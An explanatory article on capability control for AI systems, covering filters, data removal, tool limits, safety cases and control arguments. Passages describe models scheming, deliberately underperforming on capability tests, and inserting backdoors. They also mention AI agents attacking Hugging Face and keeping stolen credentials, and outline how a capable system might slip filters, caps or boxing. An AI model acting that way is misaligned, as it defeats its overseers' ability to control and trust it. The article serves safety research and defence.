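# Capability control for AI systems: input and output filters, knowledge removal and tool restrictions

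## What capability control is and how it differs from alignment

Capability control is the practice of limiting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, whereas alignment tries to make the system disposed to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, limit capabilities in four main ways: they screen requests before the model answers, check what it writes, keep dangerous knowledge out of it, and restrict the tools it can use. They do so partly because nobody can say with much confidence how well alignment has worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes in its report on safeguards that the field lacks reliable methods for assessing alignment. If alignment has failed without anyone noticing, capability control can still limit the harm.

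### One request, three systems

If someone asks an AI system for detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal and gets none, at least three quite different things could have happened.

The model may have learned enough virology in training to write a usable answer but politely refused. It may also have written some or all of the answer before a separate program read the text and withheld it. Or it may have given a vague or wrong answer because it lacked the knowledge, its developer having removed the relevant documents from the training data.

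These cases look almost the same to a user, but they differ under attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give content its safeguards are meant to withhold (a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain). If the only safeguard is the model's own refusal, a successful jailbreak gets the attacker the full answer, because the model was already able to write it. If a separate program checks the text, the attacker has to get past that program too. If the model never had the knowledge, no prompt can draw it out, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker can get around this kind of limit by adding the missing material to the model's input or to further training.

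A model's refusal to answer is a matter of alignment, while blocking its answer or removing the knowledge it would need is capability control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) states that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might still control an unaligned system. It also notes that there is dispute over whether anyone can make such measures strong enough for a highly capable system.

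### Why refusal training belongs with alignment

Developers teach a model to refuse with the same methods they use to teach it to be helpful. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate refusals to harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface-level behaviour but not the underlying capabilities, and further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can rapidly undo it.

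Many documents nonetheless count refusal training as a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing under attack, in a table of technical safeguards with data curation and content filters. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise lists "safety training" with input and output filters. This usage is reasonable, since refusal training does stop harmful text and anything that reduces harm can be called a safeguard.

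Capability control has the narrower job of protecting against harm even when the model's dispositions have gone wrong. Refusal can't do this because it is one of those dispositions, so it fails when training leaves the model with a bad aim or a jailbreak gets past its reluctance. Anyone who counts refusal training as both alignment and capability control is therefore counting one protection twice. The Frontier Model Forum likewise lists refusal under "behavioral alignment" and data filtering under "capability limitation". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between preventing a model from developing a harmful capability and training it to resist misuse although it has the knowledge.

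Most filters are classifiers, trained models that score a text as harmful or harmless and trigger some action when the score passes a set threshold. Like the main model, they have dispositions of their own, and they make mistakes and can be fooled. They still limit the system because the text has to pass through them, so the main model's willingness to answer doesn't decide the outcome. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, as an external control layer that does not rely on the guarded model's own refusals.

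### Bostrom's four methods and their descendants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished limiting what an AI can do, which he called capability control, from choosing its goals, which he called motivation selection and which corresponds roughly to alignment. He started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a person hires someone whose interests differ from theirs and who knows things they don't. A developer who builds a very capable AI faces a harder version of this problem. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, lists the main capability control methods in the chapter as boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

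Boxing restricts contact between the AI and the world. In a summary of Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the legal scholar John Danaher distinguishes physical from informational boxing. Physical boxing removes robot arms and other actuators, and perhaps adds a Faraday cage, since a machine could in principle generate radio signals by moving electrons in its processors. Informational boxing limits how the AI can communicate, in the extreme case to yes-or-no answers on a teletype. Bostrom worried that a clever system might manipulate the person reading its answers.

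Sandboxes and tool permissions are the clearest modern descendants of boxing. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can access. The Frontier Model Forum describes sandboxes with limited network access and restricted file permissions, as well as rules that require a person's approval before a model executes code. Input and output filters also derive partly from informational boxing, with a classifier as the gatekeeper.

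Stunting limits the AI itself by giving it slow hardware, less memory or a narrow range of data. Restricting data was a precursor to data filtering, which leaves chosen documents out of the training set, and more loosely to unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Bostrom thought the right amount of stunting was hard to find, because too much makes the AI useless and too little lets it overcome the limits. He doubted that even restricting an AI's data to peptide chemistry would confine its knowledge to that subject, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could infer a good deal more from the data. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same concern about today's models, warning that a model may assemble a dangerous capability from pieces of training data that each look benign.

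Tripwires shut a project down when a detector goes off. Bostrom described three kinds: detectors for attempts to break out, regular tests for new abilities, and monitoring of the AI's internal processing. The current counterpart of the first is software that monitors running systems. AI companies still include ability tests in their safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's framework requires further development to stop at its "Critical" capability level until specified safeguards are in place. The current counterpart of internal monitoring is linear probes, small classifiers that read a model's intermediate computations instead of its text.

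None of the four mechanisms in use today clearly descends from incentive methods. Bostrom's most detailed incentive proposal was an AI that values only secret reward tokens. The first token would be worth 99% of everything the AI could ever gain, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on, so a long plot would risk almost everything for almost nothing. In the IEET summary, Danaher found this class of methods slightly confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. The token scheme supports his view, since it works only on an AI that wants the tokens.

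These similarities are in function, and the setting has changed a good deal. Bostrom was thinking about a superintelligent machine working against the people who control it, while much of today's filtering is aimed at users who want something harmful from a model that has no plan of its own. The old reservation about capability control still applies, though. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* compare it to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution. They add that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained AI might turn out almost as useful as one that shares its owners' goals.

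### Capability control as a goal of its own

In practice, the two goals have run together because developers pursue both in the same round of training after pretraining. In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou, Krueger and Weller (2026) argue for separating them. They define capability control as interventions that draw and enforce boundaries on what a model may do, so that nobody can elicit a forbidden capability in ordinary or adversarial use. On their account, alignment is soft because it depends on context, and an attacker can exploit that dependence. An explanation that suits a classroom, for example, may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Capability control instead sets hard limits that apply in every context, such as a ban on operational guidance for making human pathogens more lethal.

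They sort the available controls by where they act in a model's life:

- **Data level.** Developers filter, curate or synthesise what the model learns from. To remove a capability this way they must find nearly all the documents that give rise to it, and if it survives anyway they have to retrain at great expense.
- **Learning level.** Further training, or editing of the model's internals, changes a capability the model already has. It can work from an incomplete set of examples, but more training can often reverse it.
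- **System level.** Filters, monitors and access rules surround the finished model. Some of these can give deterministic guarantees, which matters when a model can operate a bank account. They offer little for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, because whoever downloads it can run it without the surroundings.

The distinction between suppression and removal cuts across these levels. Suppression hides a capability that remains in the model's weights (the numbers set during training), while removal leaves nothing to recover. Siddiqui and colleagues hold that refusal training and RLHF mainly suppress capabilities. Data filtering and unlearning are meant to remove them, they argue, but unlearning often leaves traces from which the knowledge can re-emerge. Telling suppression from removal is an unsolved problem, because a model's failure to show a capability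 in a test is weak evidence that the capability is gone.

Filters also suppress knowledge without removing it. The model behind an output filter retains all its knowledge, but the deployed system as a whole can no longer hand it over. Suppression alone therefore doesn't settle whether a measure belongs to alignment or to control. It also matters whether the suppression comes from the model's own disposition or from something outside the model. The paper's classification looks weakest on this point. Siddiqui and colleagues place refusal training and RLHF under learning-level capability control, yet they say these methods produce soft, context-dependent behaviour that a determined attacker can undo, which is their complaint against alignment.

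One objection to capability control is that a fully aligned model would keep its own dangerous abilities in check, making separate limits redundant. One reply is that context-sensitive behaviour needs a hard backstop. This doesn't answer the objection for a perfectly aligned model, but nobody can currently show that a model is perfectly aligned. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) reaches a similar view by considering how to stop a system. It argues that a model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may still fail to yield when it receives a stop signal or is using tools in a risky way.

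The other objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove one hazardous part without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accept much of this and aim instead to make the knowledge hard enough to extract that most realistic attackers give up. That is a sensible aim, though it falls short of preventing extraction entirely.

The paper also conjectures that capability control, rather than alignment itself, causes most of the performance loss known as the alignment tax. It cites over-refusal, in which models decline harmless requests, as evidence. But over-refusal is a known side effect of refusal training, so it supports the conjecture only if refusal training counts as capability control. The paper reports no experiment that would separate the performance lost to capability control from the performance lost to alignment.

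### Where each mechanism acts on a request

Suppose a graduate student asks an AI assistant, which can search the web and run code, how a certain virus evades the immune system. The question concerns dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, vaccine developers and people who want to make a pathogen both need virology.

The earliest of the four mechanisms, filtering the training data, happened long before the student typed anything. If the developer used it, certain documents never reached the model, and they won't during the conversation unless someone supplies their contents. If the developer also used unlearning, that happened before release too.

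An input filter first scores the request with a classifier. If the score is below a threshold, the request goes through to the model. If it is above the threshold, the system may block the request, rewrite it, or route it elsewhere, for instance to a less capable model (a fallback). If the student's question passes, the model starts to compose an answer and may decline at this point. That refusal comes from alignment, even though there are controls before and after it.

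The model may try to act outside the conversation, for example by searching for recent papers or running an analysis. The permission system determines whether each action goes ahead. Under the principle of least privilege, the assistant has only the permissions its task needs, so it might be able to read public web pages but not send email, and its code runs inside a sandbox. This loop can repeat many times before the student sees any of the response.

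The output filter, which comes last, checks the model's text during or after generation and can redact a passage or stop the reply. Unlike the input filter, it can check what the model wrote, which matters because an innocent-looking question sometimes gets a dangerous answer. By this stage, the student, whose purpose is legitimate, has passed several points where a classifier could have wrongly blocked them.

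A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately does not go through any of these points, so only the changes the developer made to the weights still apply.

### Defense in depth

Defense in depth is the use of several safeguards, so that one can hold when another fails. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of connected trenches so that a breach of the front line would not become a breakthrough. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the image. Their "lines of defense" ran from sealed fuel rods and shielding walls to a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. In a 1957 report quoted by the NRC (2016), the Atomic Energy Commission held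 that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached". The phrase "defense in depth" itself seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, again at Hanford. According to Teitler (2016) in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, the US National Security Agency later applied the military strategy to computer networks, partly to slow down intruders who had already got in. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that even within nuclear regulation, the term had not been used or defined consistently.

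AI developers have adopted the idea of layering safeguards because individual safeguards fail. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. They compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, an image that *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, traces to work by Reason in 1990. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. A second safeguard therefore adds less protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer can use another instance of the same model as the classifier that guards it. Such a classifier may well share some of the model's weaknesses.

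## How limiting capability bounds harm when alignment fails

An AI system does harm only if something leads it to attempt a harmful action, it is able to carry that action out, and nothing stops it. Alignment addresses the first condition, and capability control addresses the other two.

### Harm as a sum

Take a fixed period, say a year of use, and list the kinds of harm a system could do in it, such as a fraudulent payment, a wiped database or a working recipe for a pathogen. The total harm to expect is a sum over that list:

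Expected harm = Σ [*n* × *a* × (1 − *b*) × *s*]

For each kind of harm, *n* is the expected number of attempts, *a* is the share that would succeed without safeguards, *b* is the share of those that safeguards block, and *s* is the average damage from each attempt that gets through.

"Attempt" is used broadly here to mean any occasion on which the model would act in a way that leads to the harm, whether because a user asked for it and the model is willing, because the model has a bad goal of its own, or because it has misunderstood the job. Training a model to refuse therefore lowers *n*, which is consistent with classing it as alignment. Keeping knowledge out of the model or taking away a tool lowers *a*. Filters and permission checks raise *b*.

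Because the factors multiply, a term is zero if any of its factors is zero. A model with no route to a bank account can't send a fraudulent payment, however bad its aims. But the factors are also correlated, which makes the sum harder to use than it looks. Attackers try more often once they hear that an attack works, and a more capable model may both succeed more often and get past more blocks. The value of *b* that a developer measures on a standard set of test attacks may differ from its value on future attacks.

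Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, make much the same division in words. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already write them. Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to someone who might steal a diamond. An infant can't steal it (an inability argument, that *a* is close to zero). A robber in jail can't get to it (a control argument, that *b* is close to one). A trustworthy person will leave it alone (a trustworthiness argument, that *n* is close to zero). They add a fourth argument, deference, in which people accept the word of a credible AI adviser that a system is safe. Deference concerns who judges the system's safety, so it has no factor of its own.

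### Making harm rarer and making it smaller

Safety engineers usually care about the size of a harm as well as its frequency. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a threshold that covers both: a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more in any year. A developer could meet the threshold by making such events rarer, or by making sure that nothing the system does can kill that many people. The two approaches give very different protection once alignment has failed.

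Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's invoices attempts 1,000 bad payments of $10,000 each. A filter that catches 99% of them lets ten through, and the company loses $100,000. If there were no filter but the company's bank limited the agent's payments to $500 in total, the company would lose at most $500. To do as well on average, the filter would have to catch 99.995% of the bad payments.

If the agent attempts 100,000 bad payments, the filter lets through $10 million, while the cap still limits the loss to $500. Once alignment has failed, nobody knows *n*, the number of attempts. The filter lets through a small fraction of them, so the loss still depends on *n* and remains unknown, whereas the cap limits the loss whatever *n* is.

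The 99% is also an average over the payments used to test the filter. A fraudster or a misaligned agent that finds one kind of payment the filter misses can repeat it, and for those repeats *b* is close to zero.

The cap only works if it covers total spending and is enforced outside the model. A limit of $500 per payment would allow 1,000 payments of $499, for a loss of $499,000, which is worse than with the filter. An instruction telling the agent to spend no more than $500 relies on the agent's good behaviour, which is what has failed. In *Position*, Siddiqui and colleagues also treat such outside limits as a primary line of defence for agents.

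Even a well-placed cap limits only the kind of harm it measures. With the $500 limit in place, the agent could still email the customer list to a stranger. The limit also prevents the company from using the agent to pay a legitimate $600 bill. Some harms have no natural cap. Working instructions for making a pathogen more lethal could do their full damage after a single leak, because whoever receives them can copy them. For such harms, a developer can lower *a* or raise *b* but cannot set an equivalent of the $500 limit.

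### Three sources of danger

Harm can come from a malicious user, a misaligned model or an honest mistake. A malicious user wants the harm, and a compliant model helps as it would with any other task. When the model is misaligned, the user may be innocent. For example, a programmer asks for a routine code change, and the model, pursuing another aim, adds a backdoor. In an honest mistake, neither the user nor the model intends harm.

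Mistakes get less attention in this field than the other two, though they can be very expensive. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples from ordinary software. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost it over $460 million. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Nobody in either case needed to be cunning. A single change went through a privileged channel, and the ordinary checks failed. (The reviewers use both as examples of severe harm, though they set the bar for financial loss at $1 billion, which Knight Capital doesn't reach.)

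According to the same review, Google DeepMind's safety framework tests for dangerous capabilities in three categories, which are misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The framework does not cover mistakes, which other DeepMind work discusses, or mixed cases, such as a malicious user whose model is also misaligned.

The table sets the four mechanisms against the three sources. Its judgements follow from how each mechanism works, not from a side-by-side test.

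| Mechanism | Malicious user, compliant model | Misaligned model, innocent user | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Helps when the request shows the harmful purpose | Does little, because the request is harmless | Does little, for the same reason |
| Output filter | Helps, even when the request looked innocent | Helps if the harm shows in the text; a capable model may disguise it | Helps a little; a plausible error looks like ordinary text |
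| Keeping knowledge out of the model | Helps, unless the user supplies what is missing | Helps against plans that need that knowledge | Does little, since most mistakes use ordinary skills |
| Tool restrictions | Help when the harm needs an action; do little when the text itself is the harm | Help a great deal | Help a great deal |

An input filter does little when the danger starts in the model, because it checks only what goes in. A programmer's request for a routine change, for example, contains nothing for a classifier to flag. Attacks that hide instructions in a web page or document are a partial exception, since a filter can check that material before the model reads it, but the danger then comes from an outside attacker rather than from the model or its user.

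The Frontier Model Forum notes that methods of detecting harmful use can help against both misuse and misalignment. This is more true of output filters than of input filters. Of the measures in the table, tool restrictions apply most broadly, because a spending cap works the same way whether a thief, a misaligned model or a misplaced decimal point caused the payment. They are weakest against a user who only wants information, and filters and knowledge removal matter most in that case.

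### The inability argument

The simplest argument that a system is safe is that it isn't capable enough to do anything dangerous. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) define inability in *Safety case template for frontier AI* as being incapable of some harm "even absent any safeguards", and observe that developers at the time largely relied on such arguments, explicitly or implicitly. An inability argument doesn't depend on the model's aims or on a filter or sandbox, so it would hold even if someone stole the model or the developer released its weights.

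Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer would build the argument. A red team lists the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if the model had no restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model capable of the dangerous task should be able to do. For example, answering questions about bioweapon development stands in for developing a weapon. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting missed. If the model still fails by a wide margin, the developer concludes that it couldn't cause a catastrophe in any of the listed ways.

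For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues propose starting with the easiest plan. In one of their examples, the question is whether the model lets a person with no technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A model that can't provide this much help is unlikely to be dangerous when more skilled people use it. The tests are mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system. They don't cover new kinds of attack, because nobody can write a proxy task for an attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring for such attacks after release.

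Inability arguments weaken as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate them strong as evidence but weak on scalability, meaning how well they apply to very powerful systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough online to keep copying itself. Test results also become harder to trust, because a more advanced model might do badly on purpose, and its failure would then be weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

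An inability argument therefore needs an expiry date. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once that allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case.

DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difficulty in practice. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used proxy tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers dispute that severe harm requires such stealth. They cite Knight Capital and CrowdStrike,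 where ordinary people under ordinary oversight did enormous damage without any stealth. Another concern, which they call fundamental, is that the developer is working to build many of the abilities that would undo the case. DeepMind has commercial reasons to increase situational awareness, for example, because it makes a model more useful.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that DeepMind's inability case was a control case, since it assumed that the model would work under the company's own oversight. A customer who licenses the model doesn't get that oversight. They tried to reuse the case for RobotCorp, an invented company that made robots that share a workspace with people and wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini. The case didn't transfer, both because the oversight was missing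 and because the case dealt only with harm on a scale the reviewers had put above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

Barrett and colleagues now expect that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. This forecast rests on one incident, but it fits the trend that Clymer and colleagues predicted. If the forecast is right, developers can no longer rely on *a* being small by default. They have to make it small by keeping knowledge or tools away from the model, or depend on *b*.

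Depending on *b* is difficult in practice. The RobotCorp team could not make a case for deploying the agent as first planned. It added controls on the agent's code and changed the robots, but even then it stopped short of deciding whether to deploy and instead considered whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The team left several doubts open, including whether its safeguards might share a failure mode.

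### The objection that alignment is enough

If alignment reduced *n* to zero for every harm, the sum would be zero whatever the other factors were, and capability limits would only make the model less useful. This argument has some practical force. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that models with stronger alignment might need fewer access restrictions.

But the objection holds only if *n* is zero, and a well-aligned model doesn't guarantee that, because honest mistakes also count as attempts. Knight Capital sent four million orders by mistake, despite good intentions. A spending cap would limit the damage from an aligned agent's error as readily as from a hostile agent's theft.

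The effect of alignment also depends on what the model is aligned with. In *Position*, Siddiqui and colleagues object that a model that perfectly followed its user's instructions would be the ideal assistant for a malicious user. A model that followed its developer's intentions would do better, since it would refuse requests it recognised as harmful. But even a model with excellent aims can be deceived, because it has to work out who is asking and why, often from a few lines of text that the person might have written to mislead it.

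Clymer and colleagues identify two obstacles to showing that a model will keep behaving well. The first is that inputs that trigger catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to appear in tests but still appear in use. The second is that test conditions may differ from real ones, for example when millions of users put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. They think overcoming these obstacles for advanced systems will probably require fundamental advances in research. Two years later, Barrett and colleagues knew of no safety case that used a model's alignment to argue that it could do no harm in any setting.

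Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a model is aligned. The harm an unaligned version could do still counts toward the expected harm, at a weight of 1%. That 1% matters little if the worst outcome is a lost afternoon's work, but it is far too high if the worst outcome is a pandemic, and a limit that makes the model slightly less useful then seems worthwhile. So the objection is strongest where the possible harm is small or the limit makes the model much less useful, and it is weak for the catastrophic harms that capability control mostly aims to prevent.

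### The objection from greater intelligence

The other main objection is that if alignment fails, the limits will fail too, because a system much more capable than its keepers would find a way round them. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that if you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely, over years of your own time, come up with helpful advice that would happen to set you free.

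Bostrom took a similar view in *Superintelligence*, where he called capability control at best a temporary and auxiliary measure. Unless people plan to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they will eventually have to get its goals right.

The structure of control arguments supports him. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer who argues from control has to show that neither users nor the AI system can evade the safeguards. That is also a claim about inability, and it should weaken as AI progresses for the same reasons as the original inability claim. Clymer and colleagues accordingly expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness. Knowledge removal looks especially vulnerable to progress, because a better reasoner may more easily rebuild the missing parts from what remains.

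One reply is that some limits depend less than others on outthinking the system. A classifier that reads the model's text has to judge it, and a cleverer model may produce text that the classifier misjudges. The bank's $500 cap doesn't depend on judging the agent's reasons, so the agent can't get past it with a better argument. It would have to find a flaw in the bank's software, steal a password or talk an employee into raising the cap. Greater intelligence would help with all of these, so the reply only partly answers the objection. Barrett and colleagues say the Hugging Face attack looks more like a security engineering problem than a new conceptual one, which suggests that a better-built barrier might have held. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can say the same after almost any breach. Their unresolved doubts also include an agent that acts faster than its overseers can respond,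 a problem that reading its output more carefully would not fix.

The objection is about a model that works against the people controlling it. When the danger is a malicious user, a smarter model makes the limits easier to bypass only if the user can get the model to help. Nobody is trying to bypass them when the harm comes from an honest mistake. Capability control could therefore stay useful against mistakes long after it stops being reliable against a hostile superintelligence.

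In the case Bostrom had in mind, capability limits are temporary, but that is a weak reason to do without them if people use the time to get better at alignment. Because the limits are temporary, developers should treat each one as provisional. RobotCorp's draft safety case was to last three months, and if the company moved to a newer version of Gemini in that time, the agent would lose permission to add code to the company's products until the team had rechecked the case.

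## Input filtering: stopping requests before the model answers

If an input filter catches a dangerous request, the model never writes a harmful answer, and the provider doesn't pay to generate text it would have to throw away. But the filter has to judge the request without knowing what the answer would be.

### From request to decision

An input filter may receive the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached documents and the deploying company's instructions as well as the request itself. This context matters because a question such as "how long does that step take?" could be about making bread or making nerve gas. The Frontier Model Forum says a detection system can also analyse the user's past interactions.

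The classifier's score is often an estimated probability that the request is harmful. If the score is above the threshold, the provider can refuse, end the session, ask a person to review the request or, in severe cases, tell the police. It can also have a weaker model answer instead. it-daily's *Anthropic Reveals Hidden AI Limits After Developer Outcry* reports that Anthropic drew complaints when it did this with Claude Fable 5 without making the switch visible.

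A system can have more than one threshold. For example, a provider might send requests that score between 0.5 and 0.9 to the weaker model and refuse those that score above 0.9.

### Keyword rules, prompted models and trained classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but it takes no account of meaning. A rule against the word "ricin" blocks a crime novelist and misses a request that describes the poison without naming it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call such rules syntactic, because they concern the form of a text, and contrast them with semantic rules, which concern what it means. (They use "censorship" for any attempt by a provider to regulate a model's inputs or outputs.)

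A provider can apply a semantic rule by asking a language model whether a request is harmful. A prompted classifier like this is easy to set up, and changing the policy only requires rewriting the prompt. But each request needs an extra run of a large model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a smaller model would use less computation but might be less accurate.

Developers can instead train a model specifically for filtering, as Meta did with Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) and Google did with the ShieldGemma family (2 to 27 billion). These models take longer to develop than a prompt but tend to cost less to run.

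In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared prompted filters with trained ones. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter with no examples, with an instruction to reason step by step, or with 32 examples. The trained classifiers, built from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked the most attacks, caused the fewest extra refusals and added the least computation, 23.7% on top of the main model's. Anthropic built both the classifiers and the test attacks, so an outside comparison would be more convincing. The result is still plausible, because training can show a model far more borderline cases than fit in a prompt.

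Linear probes use even less compute, but they depend on the main model's internals, so developers usually have to retrain them for each new version.

### Training a classifier from written rules

A trained classifier needs many examples of dangerous requests, but few real ones are available. Sharma and colleagues generated their examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Their chemical weapons version permits content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production.

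They gave these rules to a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and had it write requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and added variants based on known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in different forms. A further model generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also added a large pool of ordinary, harmless requests from contractors, not from Anthropic's customers.

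The input classifier was a language model trained to read each request inside a template that described the task and predict the correct label as the next piece of text. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones. A classifier that has seen only dangerous chemistry may conclude that all chemistry is dangerous. Anthropic's first prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The team then greatly expanded the list of harmless content, added more variations and reset the thresholds. With the same weapons rules, the newer version wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic and also let through fewer of the attacks in a test sample. Resetting the threshold alone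 could not have achieved both. (The attackers had designed those attacks for the prototype, however, so the newer version's advantage may be partly an artefact.)

Input classification seems to provide much of the prototype's protection. On a sample of attacks from human red-teaming, adding the input classifier alone cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%.

If the model that writes the synthetic training data never produces examples of some kind of dangerous request, the classifier can't learn from them. Sharma and colleagues found that more data and more kinds of variation generally helped, but this doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a type of request that nobody had imagined.

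### Thresholds and base rates

A filter's recall is the share of dangerous requests that it flags. This is the filter's contribution to *b*, the share of harmful attempts that safeguards block. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but also the false-positive rate.

Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The guarded system could wrongly flag at most 5% of single-turn requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on WildChat's longer conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

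When dangerous requests are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is very low. For example, if a provider received 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, a filter with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 10 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
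| Harmless requests | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The filter stops nearly all the dangerous requests, but only about 1% of its alarms are correct (9.9 out of roughly 1,010). For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of its value in the example.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the provider does after an alarm. If it sends the request to a weaker model, a thousand people get a slightly worse answer and the filter keeps ten dangerous requests from the best model, which looks like a good trade. If it closes the account or calls the police, the same filter is intolerable. A provider can therefore use a lower threshold for mild actions than for severe ones.

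These rates are also hard to measure. In the invented example, a developer would have to read about 100,000 real requests to find one dangerous one, so developers usually estimate recall on attacks they have written or commissioned. False positives are easier to count, although the numbers can be small. Using a sample of 5,000 conversations, Sharma and colleagues estimated that their chemical weapons classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, a net increase of 19 refused conversations.

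### What a request cannot reveal

Even the best classifier will make some errors, because some requests don't contain enough information to judge them. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner type the same sentence about a virus, a filter that checks only that sentence will either block the researcher or let the poisoner through. Outside evidence, such as a verified job at a laboratory, can help distinguish them. The Frontier Model Forum describes giving verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens.

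In other cases the harm appears only in the answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The user might have asked only for ways to save money.

A person can also spread a harmful task over many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* cites an example from Axios in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system administrator might ask any of these questions. The requests may also come from different accounts, or from an AI agent that hands parts of the job to other agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic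 wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic documented an operation of this kind against roughly 50 organisations, in which the agent also kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Stolen credentials create a similar problem, because a thief using a bank's access key can send requests that each look like the bank's normal business.

### Looking across requests

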